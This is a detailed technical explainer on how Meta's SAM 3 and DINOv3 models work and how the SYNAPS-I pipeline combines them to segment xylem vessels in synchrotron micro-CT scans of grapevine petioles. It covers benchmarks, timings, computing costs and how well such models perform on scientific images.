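When a user asked for something that was not in the image, earlier detectors tended to return the closest match, because each object query had to both locate an object and check whether it was the right kind. Locating an object's border requires focusing on one small area, but recognising the object often takes the whole scene.

SAM 3 separates the two with a presence token, an extra vector whose only task is to estimate whether the concept appears anywhere in the image. The final score of a query is a product:

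p(query matches) = p(query matches | concept present) × p(concept present)

If a query fits the phrase with a probability of 0.9, but the concept has only a 0.1 chance of being in the image, the final score is 0.09. This is below the 0.5 threshold used in the tests, so the model returns nothing.

The presence token raised the overall score by 1.5 points, from 50.7 to 52.2. Training on hard negatives helped far more, raising the score from 28.3 with none to 43.0 with 30 per image. Hard negatives are phrases for things that are absent but easy to confuse with something in the picture, such as "tabby cat" for a photograph of a Siamese.

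A user who knows that an object is in the image can set the presence probability to 1. For example, someone scanning a vine stem knows that it contains vessels, so the model's estimate could only introduce error.

### Following an object from frame to frame

SAM 3 also works on video. On each new frame, a tracker predicts where the objects from the previous frame have gone, and the detector searches the frame afresh. The software then matches the two sets of masks by their overlap (IoU). A detection that matches no existing object starts a new track.

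The tracker relies on a memory bank, which stores features of the object from earlier frames and from the frame where it first appeared. To find the object again, the tracker compares the current frame with these. The danger is that a bad mask gets into the memory and spoils the frames after it. SAM 3 has several safeguards against this:

- It keeps only frames in which the object is clearly visible.
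- It holds back its output for 15 frames and drops a new track if the detector confirms it in fewer than half of them.
- Every 16 frames, it replaces the tracker's mask with the detector's, if both are confident and agree closely.

On one set of test videos, the full system scored 30.3, compared with 25.7 for a version that detected objects in each frame and linked them without this memory. Scientists can treat the slices of a 3D scan as video frames, so the tracker follows a vessel along the stem instead of through time.

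The computation this memory requires grows in proportion to the number of objects, because SAM 3 tracks each one separately. One chip can follow only about five objects at close to normal video speed. Version 3.1 tracks objects jointly with a shared memory. According to the model card for Meta's *SAM 3.1*, this makes it about seven times faster with 128 objects on one H100 chip, and it was more accurate on six of seven video benchmarks. The update is therefore useful for stems with hundreds of vessels.

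### How Meta made the training data

Unlike DINOv3, which needed no labels, SAM 3 needed a great many. No existing dataset had enough kinds of objects, so Meta built a labeling process that used both people and AI models. One model suggests phrases for an image, and the current version of SAM 3 draws masks for them. Two checks then determine whether each mask is good and whether the masks cover every object that matches the phrase. People correct the masks in images that fail the second check.

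At first, people did all the checking. Meta then used their decisions on 4.3 million image-phrase pairs to train two AI checkers based on its Llama language model. The checkers did about as well as people, scoring 77.7% to people's 75% on mask quality and 81.1% to people's 81.8% on completeness. With the checkers, people spent an average of 23 seconds on each pair, compared with 90 seconds when working from scratch. Meta repeatedly retrained SAM 3 on the growing collection, and people spent more and more of their time on cases the model got wrong.

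The resulting checked set has 5.2 million images, 52 million masks and 4 million different phrases. Meta also made a larger set, with 39 million images and 1.4 billion masks, that no human checked. In a smaller test model, adding this machine-made set to existing public data raised the score from 23.7 to 32.8. Adding the checked set instead raised it to 45.5, although that set has far fewer images.

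Machine-made labels may still reduce the human labeling needed to adapt SAM 3 to a new field. Carion and colleagues trained SAM 3 and the AI checkers without images of food and drink, then had them label such images without human help. With enough of these labels, a retrained model did almost as well as one trained on human-checked labels. However, micro-CT slices are not photographs, and AI checkers that have hardly seen such images would probably judge labels on them much less reliably.

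### SAM 3's benchmark results

Meta built its own benchmark, SA-Co, and Meta released it along with the model. Its main score combines two abilities:

cgF1 = 100 × pmF1 × MCC

The first factor, pmF1, measures how well the model finds and outlines objects that are present. A predicted mask counts as a hit if its IoU with the reference mask reaches a threshold, and pmF1 averages the results over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The formula is the same as for Dice, but it counts whole objects instead of pixels. The second factor, MCC, measures how reliably the model decides whether the concept is in the image. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 is equivalent to guessing and 1 means no mistakes. SAM 3 has a pmF1 of 0.661 and an MCC of 0.82, which give a score of 54.

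| Task | Measure | SAM 3 | Earlier system | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find everything that matches a phrase, images (SA-Co/Gold) | cgF1 | 54.1 | 24.6 (OWLv2) | 72.8 |
| The same in video (SA-V part of SA-Co) | cgF1 | 30.3 | 0.1 (GLEE) | 53.1 |
| Outline objects of about 1,200 kinds (LVIS) | Average precision | 48.5 | 38.5 (DINO-X) | – |
| Follow a marked object through difficult video (MOSEv2) | Region and contour accuracy | 60.3 | 53.8 (SeC) | – |
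| Outline an object after one click (37 datasets) | Mean IoU | 66.1 | 66.4 (SAM 2.1) | – |
| The same after five clicks | Mean IoU | 85.1 | 84.3 (SAM 2.1) | – |

SAM 3 more than doubles the best earlier score on SA-Co/Gold. Part of this lead probably comes from the similarity between the benchmark's images and phrases and SAM 3's training data, since Meta made both with the same process. On COCO, an older test developed outside Meta that involves drawing boxes around 80 kinds of object, SAM 3 scored 56.4 and DINO-X scored 56.0.

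The last two rows matter for anyone who already has an earlier version. When a user clicks on an object to mark where it is, SAM 3 outlines it barely better than SAM 2.1 does, so the improvement is mainly in finding objects.

Three people labelled many of the test images, and the benchmark bases its human score on the two who agreed best. This gives a score of 76.2 on those images, but two annotators picked at random score only 55.5. Even trained people often disagree about what a phrase covers and where an object ends. SAM 3 also benefits from best-match scoring, because the benchmark compares its masks with whichever of the three people's labels fits best.

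### Why the two fit together, and what they lack for X-ray volumes

In Meta's account of SYNAPS-I, DINOv3 handles identification. SAM 3 can also identify things, but it does so through words, which causes problems with scientific images. Carion and colleagues report that it struggles with specialised concepts such as medical terms, especially in unusual kinds of image such as thermal pictures. Looking for a "xylem vessel" in a grey X-ray slice combines both difficulties.

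DINOv3 avoids the problem because it doesn't need the word. A researcher can mark some patches as vessel and others as wood, then train a small classifier on their features. A few labels help a lot here. Meta also made a version of ViT-L that accepts text, which scored 24.7 on ADE20k from category names alone, while the ordinary ViT-L scored 54.9 with a single layer trained on labelled images.

DINOv3's weakness is its coarse grid of 16-pixel patches. A vessel 20 pixels wide covers only a few patches, and an outline made of whole patches looks like a staircase. SAM 3 also starts from patches, but its mask head, trained on more than a billion masks, refines the result to single pixels. A vessel's outline looks much like that of any other round object, so SAM 3's ability to trace outlines should carry over to X-ray slices better than its vocabulary does.

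Neither model was made for volumes, and both encoders process flat images, so a vessel's features don't reflect how it continues in the next slice. SAM 3's tracker can link the slices, but it was trained on videos of people, animals and vehicles, which do not branch and merge as vessels can. DINOv3 has no way to link slices, so a vessel could be classified correctly in one slice and wrongly in the next, although DINOv3 matched points between different views of an object better than its predecessor (64.4% against 60.1%).

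Grey values are another difficulty. In a micro-CT image, a voxel's shade reflects how strongly the material absorbs X-rays, and so shows whether a vessel is full or empty. DINO-type training usually changes the brightness and colour of the crops at random, so that the model learns to recognise a dog in any light. This may make the features less sensitive to the differences in shade that a drought study needs to detect.

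SAM 3 normally rescales every image to 1,008 by 1,008 pixels. A slice twice as wide and tall would lose half its resolution in each direction, so a vessel 10 pixels across would shrink to 5. With 200 queries, SAM 3 can return at most 200 separate objects at a time, though its map of all matching pixels has no such limit. Cutting each slice into tiles would solve both problems, but it would take more computing and some care where the tiles meet.

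A model trained on X-ray images from the start might avoid some of these weaknesses, but Meta's experience with satellite images suggests that the advantage depends on the task. Siméoni and colleagues trained a second DINOv3 on 493 million satellite images. Its estimates of tree height in France had an average error of 2.02 metres, against 2.17 for the standard model. The standard model scored slightly higher across six segmentation tasks, with 75.9 against 75.0. Satellite images are closer to ordinary photographs than X-ray slices are, so the result may not fully apply to X-ray images.

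Fine-tuning a model is much cheaper than training a new one. On a collection of 100 specialised datasets, SAM 3 scored only 15.2 at drawing boxes around objects when given only their names, while Grounding DINO, an older detector, scored 15.7. After fine-tuning on ten examples per category, SAM 3 scored 36.5 and Grounding DINO 33.7.

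## From X-ray scan to labelled volume: the SYNAPS-I pipeline

The vine images come from beamline 8.3.2 at the Advanced Light Source. Meta describes the samples as stems, but the SYNAPS-I team's published tests used petioles, the stalks that join leaves to the stem. Petioles contain the same kind of water-carrying vessels as stems. Anyone can download 14 of the scans from the *Grapevine Petiole* page of TomoBank, a public collection of tomography data. Six show one petiole as it dried, and eight show another.

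Meta gives only an outline of the pipeline. The supplementary material of the team's technical paper, *AI-Driven Scan-to-Discovery in 20 Minutes* (Chong, Abramov and colleagues, 2026), has much more detail, including how long each stage took and how the work is divided between the two models. Hexemer is a co-author, along with researchers from all five SYNAPS-I laboratories. The most detailed timings are for the first of the six scans, named petiole 22.

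### Why the vessels matter

Xylem is the tissue that carries water from a plant's roots to its leaves through tubes called vessels. Evaporation from the leaves pulls the water upwards, putting it under tension, which increases as the soil dries. If the tension becomes too great, gas enters a vessel and expands into a bubble, or embolism, that stops the vessel from carrying water. According to the Advanced Light Source, these blockages weaken and eventually kill a plant. Grapevines are very good at clearing them, and researchers have used beamline 8.3.2 to study whether the vines can do so without pressure from the roots.

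The number of air-filled vessels is therefore a sign of drought stress, but their width matters even more. The flow through a narrow tube rises with the fourth power of its diameter d. If the vessels worked as separate pipes, the share of the plant's water transport lost to embolism would be:

Loss = 1 − (Σ d⁴ over water-filled vessels) / (Σ d⁴ over all vessels)

Suppose a petiole has nine vessels 50 micrometres wide and one 100 micrometres wide. Flow scales with the fourth power of width, so the wide vessel carries 16 times as much as each of the others. If it fills with air, the petiole loses 64% of its transport, though only a tenth of its vessels are blocked. For the same reason, if a model outlines a vessel 10% too wide, the estimated flow through it is 46% too high.

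Real vessels also connect through pits, thin places in their walls that gas can spread through. *Xylem network connectivity and embolism spread in grapevine (Vitis vinifera L.)* (2021) reconstructed the network of connected vessels from micro-CT images and simulated how it loses its capacity to carry water as drought gets worse. Such a study needs the three-dimensional position of every vessel, which is hard to get by slicing a plant. Slicing also destroys the sample, so nobody could follow the same petiole as it dries.

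### How the beamline records a scan

X-rays lose intensity as they pass through a sample. If I₀ is the intensity without the sample and I is the intensity that reaches the detector behind it, the total absorption along the path is:

p = −ln(I / I₀)

If half of the X-rays get through a sample, p is 0.69. Doubling the thickness of the same material lets only a quarter through and doubles p to 1.39. Air absorbs almost nothing, so an air-filled vessel appears as a dark hole in the finished image. A water-filled vessel is much closer in shade to the living tissue around it, so it is harder to find.

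In a single X-ray picture, everything along the beam's path overlaps. The beamline therefore turns the sample through 180 degrees, taking pictures throughout the turn. The other half-turn would only produce mirror images. *Investigating the existence of an osmotic barrier between xylem fibers and vessels* describes a similar experiment on sugar maple at the Australian synchrotron, in which researchers took 1,800 pictures, one every tenth of a degree.

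TomoBank lists a pixel size of 0.635 micrometres for the petiole scans, so a slice 2,560 pixels wide, the usual width from this beamline, covers 1.6 millimetres. A vessel 50 micrometres wide spans about 79 pixels, or about 31 after SAM 3's standard rescaling, so the loss of resolution mainly affects the narrowest vessels.

A typical scan at the beamline takes three minutes, according to *Accelerating Advanced Light Source Science Through Multi-Facility HPC Workflows* (Abramov, Welborn and colleagues, 2025). The times in the petiole file names suggest that the team made a new scan about every five minutes on the afternoon of February 21, 2026. The first series took 33 minutes and the second took 39.

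### From pictures to a volume

Reconstruction computes a 3D image from the pictures. For example, a slice might have four voxels, in two rows of two, of which only the top-left one absorbs X-rays, with a value of 4. A picture from the side gives the row totals, 4 and 0, and a picture from above gives the column totals, also 4 and 0. The computer spreads each total evenly back along its path and adds up the results, so the top row becomes 4 and 2, and the bottom row 2 and 0.

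The correct voxel is now the brightest, but two of its neighbours have values they shouldn't have. This blur largely disappears with many more angles and a filter that sharpens each picture first, a method called filtered back-projection.

At beamline 8.3.2 the X-rays travel in parallel lines, so each row of detector pixels records only one slice of the sample. Many computers can therefore work on different slices at once. Chong and colleagues reconstructed petiole 22 in 110 seconds on one node (a single computer within a supercomputer) and in about 20 seconds on 16 nodes.

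Iterative methods are slower but can give better images from noisy or incomplete data. They start with a guess at the volume, calculate the pictures it would produce, compare these with the real ones, correct the guess and repeat. In *Fast Large-Scale Model-Based Iterative Tomography via Exploiting Mathematical Structure, Hierarchical Optimization* (2026), such a method took about 30 minutes to reconstruct a volume of 2,048 × 2,447 × 2,447 voxels on 16 nodes of the Perlmutter supercomputer, and just under 9 minutes on 128 nodes.

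A volume with 2,048 voxels on each side has about 8.6 billion voxels and takes up about 17 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per voxel. The sugar maple volume, at 2,560 × 2,560 × 2,160 voxels, would take up 28 gigabytes at 16 bits and 57 at 32 bits. This agrees with Abramov and colleagues, who report 20 to 30 gigabytes of raw images for a typical scan and another 40 to 60 after reconstruction.

The petiole scans are smaller than usual. Petiole 22 has 9.4 gigabytes of raw data, and the largest scan the team timed has 15. A scan of the usual size would take longer to process or need more computers.

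### To the supercomputer and back

The data leave the beamline by two routes at once. The faster route streams each image to the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), Berkeley Lab's supercomputing centre, while the scan is still running. Less than ten seconds after the scan ends, the user sees three perpendicular slices through the reconstructed sample. Dula Parkinson, a scientist at the light source, says local processing used to start only after the scan and could take tens of minutes (Berkeley Lab, 2026). The first visitors to use the new system routinely were studying bird feathers.

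A preview like this is enough to show that a sample has moved or is out of position. But it has no labels, so the user still has to judge by eye which vessels have emptied.

The second route copies the finished file to NERSC and to Argonne's supercomputing centre near Chicago for full reconstruction. In the petiole tests, transfers took an average of 18 seconds to NERSC and only 24 seconds to the more distant Argonne. The software then sends the reconstructed volume back to the beamline, and users can explore it in a web browser. The team has also shown such volumes on Meta's Quest 3 virtual-reality headsets.

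In November 2025, Abramov and colleagues reported that this second route took 20 to 30 minutes without segmentation. By June 2026, the team could reconstruct and segment petiole 22 in less than half that time. The smaller file and the use of several nodes for one scan probably explain much of the speedup. The team may also have skipped converting the volumes to Zarr, a file format that stores them at several resolutions. In *ModCon Segmentation*, the developer davramov proposed adding segmentation to the route's public code for a demonstration and suggested switching off this conversion. The demonstration may therefore have been somewhat faster than the full service that users would get.

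The beamline's software submits the jobs, so visitors don't need an account at a supercomputing centre or experience using one. Those who want to run reconstructions themselves can follow ALS Computing's *Run Tomography Reconstruction Remotely at NERSC*.

### How the two models divide the segmentation

SAM 3 fails on the petiole slices without fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it finds most of the vessels, but it also outlines many phloem fibres. These are strong, thick-walled cells in the tissue that carries sugar, and in an X-ray slice they look much like water-filled vessels. The team uses DINOv3 to remove these mistakes:

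1. The fine-tuned SAM 3 outlines everything that could be a vessel.
2. At the same time, on other GPUs, DINOv3 assigns every pixel of the slice to a type of tissue. The team added a module for this and calls the combination DINOv3-Seg.
3. The software then merges the results and discards SAM 3's outlines where DINOv3-Seg found no xylem.

DINOv3-Seg can separate fibres from vessels because it takes in the whole slice, and the two lie in different parts of the petiole. Meta mentions this "global context" but doesn't explain how the pipeline uses it.

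The team trained SAM 3 to outline too many vessels rather than too few, because the merging step can delete a false vessel but can't restore a missed one. To do this, they used a combined loss, a measure of error that covers more than the boxes around the vessels. Training on the boxes alone produced fewer false outlines but missed more vessels. The weakness of this design is that an error by DINOv3-Seg, such as labelling a patch of xylem as phloem, can make the software delete correct outlines.

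Chong and colleagues tested DINOv3-Seg with six tissue types and with seven. Only the seven-type version has separate labels for water-filled and air-filled vessels, which a drought study needs. Meta's picture of the result shows full vessels in cyan and dry ones in dark purple, so the finished volume distinguishes the two. The supplementary material doesn't specify which of the two models separates them, or give the rule for borderline cases, such as an outline that lies half inside the xylem.

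The team tried the small, medium and large versions of DINOv3 (ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L). It also trained one copy of the large version on Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street scenes, before training it on the petioles (leaf stalks). This copy scored slightly higher than the model trained on petioles alone. The extra training may have helped the new module learn to divide an image into regions.

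Meta says only that the fine-tuning data came from DOE beamlines. It probably came from the expert labels on TomoBank, which cover 42 cross-sections from the 14 scans. The labels distinguish eight categories, including two kinds of pith (the soft tissue in the middle), plus regions to ignore. TomoBank doesn't give the number of experts who drew the labels or the split between training and testing.

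A few dozen slices is not unusually small for this kind of work. *From Reconstruction to Interpretation* describes another segmentation model, which some of the same researchers trained on 20 slices of rock and metal from this beamline. That model, which doesn't use SAM 3 or DINOv3, marks general categories such as pores and bright regions in any sample, and users can correct the result by hand. Neither Meta nor the supplementary material describes a similar check for the vines. A scientist who sees a labelled volume during an experiment has little time to inspect thousands of slices, so most checking would have to come later.

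The need for fine-tuning also limits who can expect a result in 15 minutes. The vine models are ready because experts have already labelled petioles. A visitor with a battery electrode would get only general categories unless a model had been fine-tuned on labelled slices of similar electrodes before the visit.

### The published timings

Meta's figure is the best known, but there are others. *Neutron and photon science facilities at a crossroads*, a May 2026 editorial by Argyriou in the journal IUCrJ, gives two different times, one in a figure caption and one in the main text. Argyriou works at the Advanced Light Source, so all of these numbers come from Meta or from people involved in the project.

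| Source | Time before | Time now | What the new time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | A month per time step | About 15 minutes | Everything up to the labelled volume's return to the beamline |
| Argyriou, figure | About a month | About 8 minutes | Segmentation |
| Argyriou, main text | Days | Under 15 minutes | Segmenting and characterising materials |
| Chong and colleagues, title | – | 20 minutes | "Scan to discovery" |
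| Chong and colleagues, petiole 22 | – | 7.7 minutes | Reconstruction, segmentation and merging |

The last figure is the sum of the average times for the three stages: 20 seconds for reconstruction, 357 for SAM 3 and 83 for merging. DINOv3-Seg adds no time because it runs alongside SAM 3 and finishes first. Across 15 petiole scans, the same sum plus transfer time is about nine minutes at either supercomputing centre.

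These times are probably compatible. The shorter ones seem to cover only the computing, and Argyriou's 8 minutes is very close to the total for petiole 22. The timings for reconstruction and the two models leave out job submission and the wait for a free place on the supercomputer. These steps and returning the results could bring the total to Meta's 15 minutes. Adding the scan itself and a first look at the volume could account for the 20 minutes in the paper's title. This breakdown is an inference from the numbers and may be wrong.

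Waiting for nodes could easily take longer than any other step. Supercomputers normally run jobs from a queue, and the NERSC set-up needs 40 GPU nodes at once. A result in 15 minutes is realistic only if the centre keeps nodes free for the beamline or gives its jobs priority. Chong and colleagues timed repeated runs on recorded scans, which measures the software well but gives little indication of how long results would take on an ordinary day at the beamline.

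Argyriou also writes that SYNAPS-I turns "petabytes of imaging data" into usable knowledge in under 15 minutes. That can't describe a single run, because a petabyte would hold more than 100,000 scans the size of petiole 22.

The month is harder to assess than the 15 minutes because neither Meta nor Argyriou explains how it was measured. A working month is about 160 hours. If the volume has around 2,000 slices, that leaves less than five minutes per slice, very little time to outline every vessel by hand. The expert probably marked only some slices and used ordinary software to fill in the rest, or the month is a rough estimate.

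The reported drop from 160 hours to 15 minutes would be a 640-fold speedup over manual work. But researchers already trained smaller neural networks on a few labelled slices and used them to segment the rest, a practice that *From Reconstruction to Interpretation* describes as well established. Meta's models would offer a far smaller gain in speed over that method, so their main advantage would have to be accuracy or less work in preparing labels.

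For the scientist at the beamline, the delay before each result matters more than the total time saved. With a new scan every five minutes, a result that takes 15 minutes arrives about three scans later. That is soon enough to notice a failed experiment and start again with a fresh petiole, whereas a month would be too late. But it is too slow for the scientist to zoom in on a particular vessel as it empties. To keep up with the whole series, the pipeline also has to process about three scans at once.

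### What a labelled volume costs in computing

Meta says that the team deployed the models on 300 A100s, an Nvidia GPU released in 2020. If all 300 worked for the full 15 minutes, one volume would cost:

300 GPUs × 0.25 hours = 75 GPU-hours

A single GPU would need just over three days for that. The actual GPU time is probably much lower, since some of the 15 minutes is spent on transfers and reconstruction, which runs on ordinary processors. The team's own tests also used fewer GPUs. The table compares Meta's description with two ways of processing petiole 22 at NERSC, where each GPU node has four A100s. The times for petiole 22 include reconstruction and merging, but the GPU-hours cover only the two models.

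| Set-up | A100s for segmentation | Time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's description | 300 | 15 minutes | 75 (at most) |
| Petiole 22, fast | 160 | 7.7 minutes | 14 |
| Petiole 22, one node per model | 8 | 62 minutes | 4 |

Meta's 300 GPUs may have processed two or more scans at once, which would bring the cost per scan much closer to the team's figure.

The eight GPUs in the last row fit into two ordinary servers, so a laboratory without a supercomputer could produce the same labelled volume in about an hour. A supercomputer is needed only to get results during the experiment, and it uses more than three times as many GPU-hours.

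Adding GPUs becomes less and less effective because part of the time stays the same however many there are. For SAM 3 on petiole 22, a simple formula describes the measurements up to 32 nodes to within a fifth, where n is the number of nodes and T the time in seconds:

T = 255 + 3,275 / n

At eight nodes, for example, the formula gives 664 seconds, and the team measured 673. On 32 nodes, the part that extra nodes can shorten takes about 100 seconds, while the fixed part still takes more than four minutes. Runs on more than 32 nodes were slightly slower. DINOv3-Seg shows the same pattern, with a fixed part of nearly three minutes.

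Argonne used an eighth as many GPUs for SAM 3 as NERSC did, yet was slightly faster on average (6.5 minutes against 7.2). This is because many of the 15 scans were small, so NERSC's extra GPUs spent most of their time on the fixed part. NERSC was faster on the largest scan.

### The move to the American Science and Security Cloud

Most of the fixed part probably comes from starting the software and loading the models into the GPUs' memory, which happens again for every scan. DOE's American Science and Security Cloud (also called the American Science Cloud) should help with this. Oak Ridge National Laboratory coordinates it, and the SYNAPS-I team demonstrated its use at the AI+ Expo in May 2026, according to Lee.

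The team now moves its files with the platform's own transfer service. The petiole timings are from the earlier setup, which used Globus, a service outside DOE. Transfers took less than half a minute with Globus, so the switch can't save much time.

The planned "Inference as a Service", which would keep trained models loaded between scans, could save far more time. If it removed all the fixed time for both models, petiole 22 would take about three and a half minutes instead of nearly eight, and the pipeline could finish one scan before the next was ready. The actual saving will be smaller, because some of the fixed time must be spent reading slices and writing results. Keeping a model loaded also makes its GPUs unavailable for other work, so the approach makes most sense if many beamlines share them.

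SYNAPS-I has enough beamlines for that, with 17 across its facilities that do tomography. McReynolds, of the Advanced Light Source, expects the platform to improve data processing for hundreds of experiments a year. The platform will also have a shared model store and data catalogue, so a team at Argonne could start from the vine models instead of Meta's originals. McReynolds gives the example of an Agriculture Department scientist who scans in California and computes in Illinois. The example may well come from the vine project, because Andrew McElrone, who provided the plants, works for that department, and supercomputers at Argonne and NERSC both processed the petiole scans.

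Brookhaven, another SYNAPS-I laboratory, already has a small version of a shared model. Kitware's *Tomviz 3.0 Released* (2026) shows SAM 3 running on a server at the laboratory's synchrotron, where users can access it through Tomviz, a free program for viewing 3D images. Given the phrase "IC feature", SAM 3 marked each wire in a ptychography image of a computer chip.

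## How well such models do on scientific images

Hexemer told Berkeley Lab that SYNAPS-I was needed because segmentation models for everyday objects do poorly on scientific data. Meta gives no accuracy figure to show how far fine-tuning has solved this, but other researchers have tested similar models on X-ray, microscope and medical images. The models often do badly without further training, and SAM 3 sometimes finds nothing. Further training can bring them close to specialised networks and sometimes lets them do better, but they still have difficulty with thin structures that touch each other, which xylem vessels often are.

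### Why scientific images are difficult

An object in a photograph usually differs from its surroundings in colour and texture, but an X-ray slice has only shades of grey, and two different things can have the same shade. For this reason, the researchers who scanned shrub stems in *Water distribution and association in plant vessels and soil pores* left out water-filled vessels and extracted only those that contained air or had dried out completely. A contrast agent can help. *The physiology of drought stress in grapevine* shows a vine cane in which the agent iohexol turns working vessels bright white, while blocked ones stay black.

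Preparing an image for the model can remove further detail. SAM-type models take 8-bit images, which have 256 shades of grey, while a 16-bit reconstruction can have 65,536. *SMAXI* (2026) describes an open-source program from Northwestern University that uses SAM on X-ray images, and warns that converting them to 8 bits alters physical values such as absorption. Users therefore have to take the outlines from the model and measure density in the original data. The same precaution would make sense for vines, because a vessel's shade shows whether it still holds water.

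Noise and reconstruction artefacts, such as false streaks, make scientific images harder still for these models. Both increase when a beamline saves time by taking fewer pictures. Tabassum and Ziabari (2024), in *Adapting Segment Anything Model (SAM) to Experimental Datasets via Fine-Tuning*, imitated such fast scans at Oak Ridge National Laboratory by using as little as a twelfth of the original pictures. Drought experiments involve the same trade-off, since a slow scan gives a cleaner image but the plant changes during the scan.

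In three-dimensional scans, these models can also lose an object partway through. *Opportunistic Promptable Segmentation* (Church, 2026) describes how SAM 2, the predecessor of SAM 3, handles a medical CT scan. The user marks an object in one slice, and the model follows it upwards and then downwards, stopping in each direction at the first slice where it predicts an empty mask. Missing a vessel in one slice can therefore cut off the rest of it. SAM 3 is less likely to make this error because its detector searches every slice afresh.

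Training can reduce all these problems, but it requires labels. *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation in Synchrotron Computed Tomography with Self-Correcting Pseudo Labels* (2026) argues that the need for good labels severely limits the use of deep learning on CT scans, since a network trained on one dataset often does poorly on another.

### Results without fine-tuning

The study closest to SYNAPS-I in its origins comes from Berkeley Lab itself. Mukherjee, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Segmentation of Scientific Images without AI-Ready Data*, tested the first version of SAM on iridium oxide catalysts, which help to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. An ion beam cuts away the sample layer by layer, and an electron microscope takes a picture of each new surface. The test set had 20 slices, half from a crystalline catalyst and half from an amorphous one. The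 scores are IoU, the measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1:

| Method | Crystalline | Amorphous |
|---|---|---|
| Otsu thresholding | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| SAM alone | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Zenesis | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Otsu thresholding splits an image into darker and lighter pixels at a single grey value. SAM did no better, because on the crystalline samples both methods tended to select the black background, where the edges were sharpest.

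Zenesis, the researchers' program, corrects this without further training of either of its models. The user types what to look for, a detector called Grounding DINO draws a box around it, and SAM outlines what is in the box. If a box is much taller or wider than those in the preceding slices, the program replaces it with their average. Users can also correct boxes by hand. The large improvement suggests that SAM's main problem on these images was finding the right region, and it could outline that region well once it had a box.

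This supports the idea of combining two models, as SYNAPS-I does, but it doesn't test the same combination, because Grounding DINO, despite its name, is a different model from DINOv3. The study also lacks a comparison with a network trained on catalyst images. Mukherjee and colleagues mention promising early results on micro-CT but give no scores.

*SMAXI* reports a much better score for SAM 2.1, an IoU above 0.95, but only on a single CT slice of a LEGO figure, one large object with clean edges. The paper also shows pictures of the program outlining pores, a circuit and a biological cell, but gives no scores for them. The LEGO test is still useful for comparing prompts. A box around the figure worked well with every version of SAM, while a single click worked well only with SAM 2.1.

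In *MedSAM3*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested SAM 3 itself on medical images. When they described the target only in words, SAM 3 had a Dice score of 0 on seven of eleven targets in two-dimensional images and video. (Dice gives higher values than IoU.) The choice of word mattered a great deal. On one set of tissue images, changing the prompt from "nuclei" to "cell" raised the score from 0 to 0.68. When the prompt was "liver", the model often outlined the lungs.

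Adding a box around the largest target area raised most of the scores considerably, but SAM 3 still did poorly on thin vessels. On the arteries and veins of the retina, it scored 0.22 with a box, while the best specialised network scored 0.77. On three-dimensional scans of lung arteries, it scored 0.53 with only a text prompt, compared with 0.83 for the best specialised network.

### Results after further training

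The usual standard of comparison is U-Net, a network design from 2015 that researchers train on labelled images of whatever they study. A later version, nnU-Net, chooses its own settings for each dataset. The table compares Meta's models with the best specialised network in the same study, using Dice scores. The SAM 3 results are from Liu, Cao and colleagues, and the DINOv3 results are from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*

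| Target | Meta's model | Score | Best specialised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel polyps | SAM 3, fine-tuned, with a box | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Breast tumours | SAM 3, fine-tuned, with a box | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Ten organ and tumour tasks, average | DINOv3 (ViT-L), frozen | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Liver vessels, one of the ten | DINOv3 (ViT-L), frozen | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The fine-tuned SAM 3 seems to match or beat the specialised networks, but the researchers drew its boxes from the correct answers. This gave it the rough location of each target, which the U-Nets were not given. When prompted with words alone, the fine-tuned model scored between 0.08 and 0.57 on the four datasets in this part of the study. These lower scores are more relevant to SYNAPS-I, because nobody at a beamline will draw boxes around hundreds of vessels. They are not the limit of what fine-tuning can do, though, as Chong and colleagues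 found that their fine-tuned SAM 3 located most of the vessels in petioles.

Liu, Chen and colleagues kept DINOv3 frozen, ran it on each slice separately and trained a small 3D network to turn the stacked features into labels. On average, this did about as well as an ordinary 3D U-Net (0.73) and clearly worse than nnU-Net. The results were more encouraging for liver vessels, which of the ten tasks most resembles tracing xylem. There, DINOv3 came within four points of nnU-Net and beat the ordinary U-Net, which scored 0.55.

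Freezing the model probably lowered these scores. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) found that the largest DINOv3, when frozen, was 3 to 7 percentage points worse at recognising diseases in chest X-rays than much smaller, fully fine-tuned models. Outlining is a different task, but the result suggests that SYNAPS-I was right to fine-tune and may not need the largest model. DINOv3 may also need relatively few labels. *Exploiting DINOv3-Based Self-Supervised Features for Robust Few-Shot Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) reports that DINOv3's features still clearly follow the shapes of organs and other structures in degraded images.

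Nerve cells under an electron microscope were much harder for DINOv3. They lie packed together with only thin membranes between them, so the main task is to keep neighbours apart. Liu, Chen and colleagues scored this with the variation of information, which adds an error for splitting one cell into several to an error for merging several into one. A perfect result is 0. On the easiest of three samples from a fly's brain, the results were:

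| Method | Splitting | Merging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 (ViT-L), frozen | 0.79 | 0.99 | 1.78 |
| Best specialised network | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

DINOv3's merging error was about four times as large, probably in part because a membrane can be much thinner than one of its coarse patches. In SYNAPS-I, SAM 3 draws the outlines, which should help, but the same risk of merging neighbours remains wherever two vessels share a thin wall.

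*SAMamba3D* (2026) tests an adapted SAM on micro-CT scans of porous materials, an imaging method closer to that of the vine work. The researchers kept SAM's original network frozen and connected it to a second network that carries information through the volume. They compared the adapted SAM with six specialised 3D networks under the same training conditions, then tested on volumes that none had trained on. They report better results for the adapted SAM, which also needed nearly 40 times less computation than nnU-Net. This is good evidence that what SAM learned from photographs can be useful in micro-CT, at least if the software also connects the slices. Meta's description of SYNAPS-I does not mention such a connection.

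In materials science too, existing SAM-based methods are inaccurate on fine structures such as grains, precipitates and microcracks, according to *IPSM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for images of zinc alloys.

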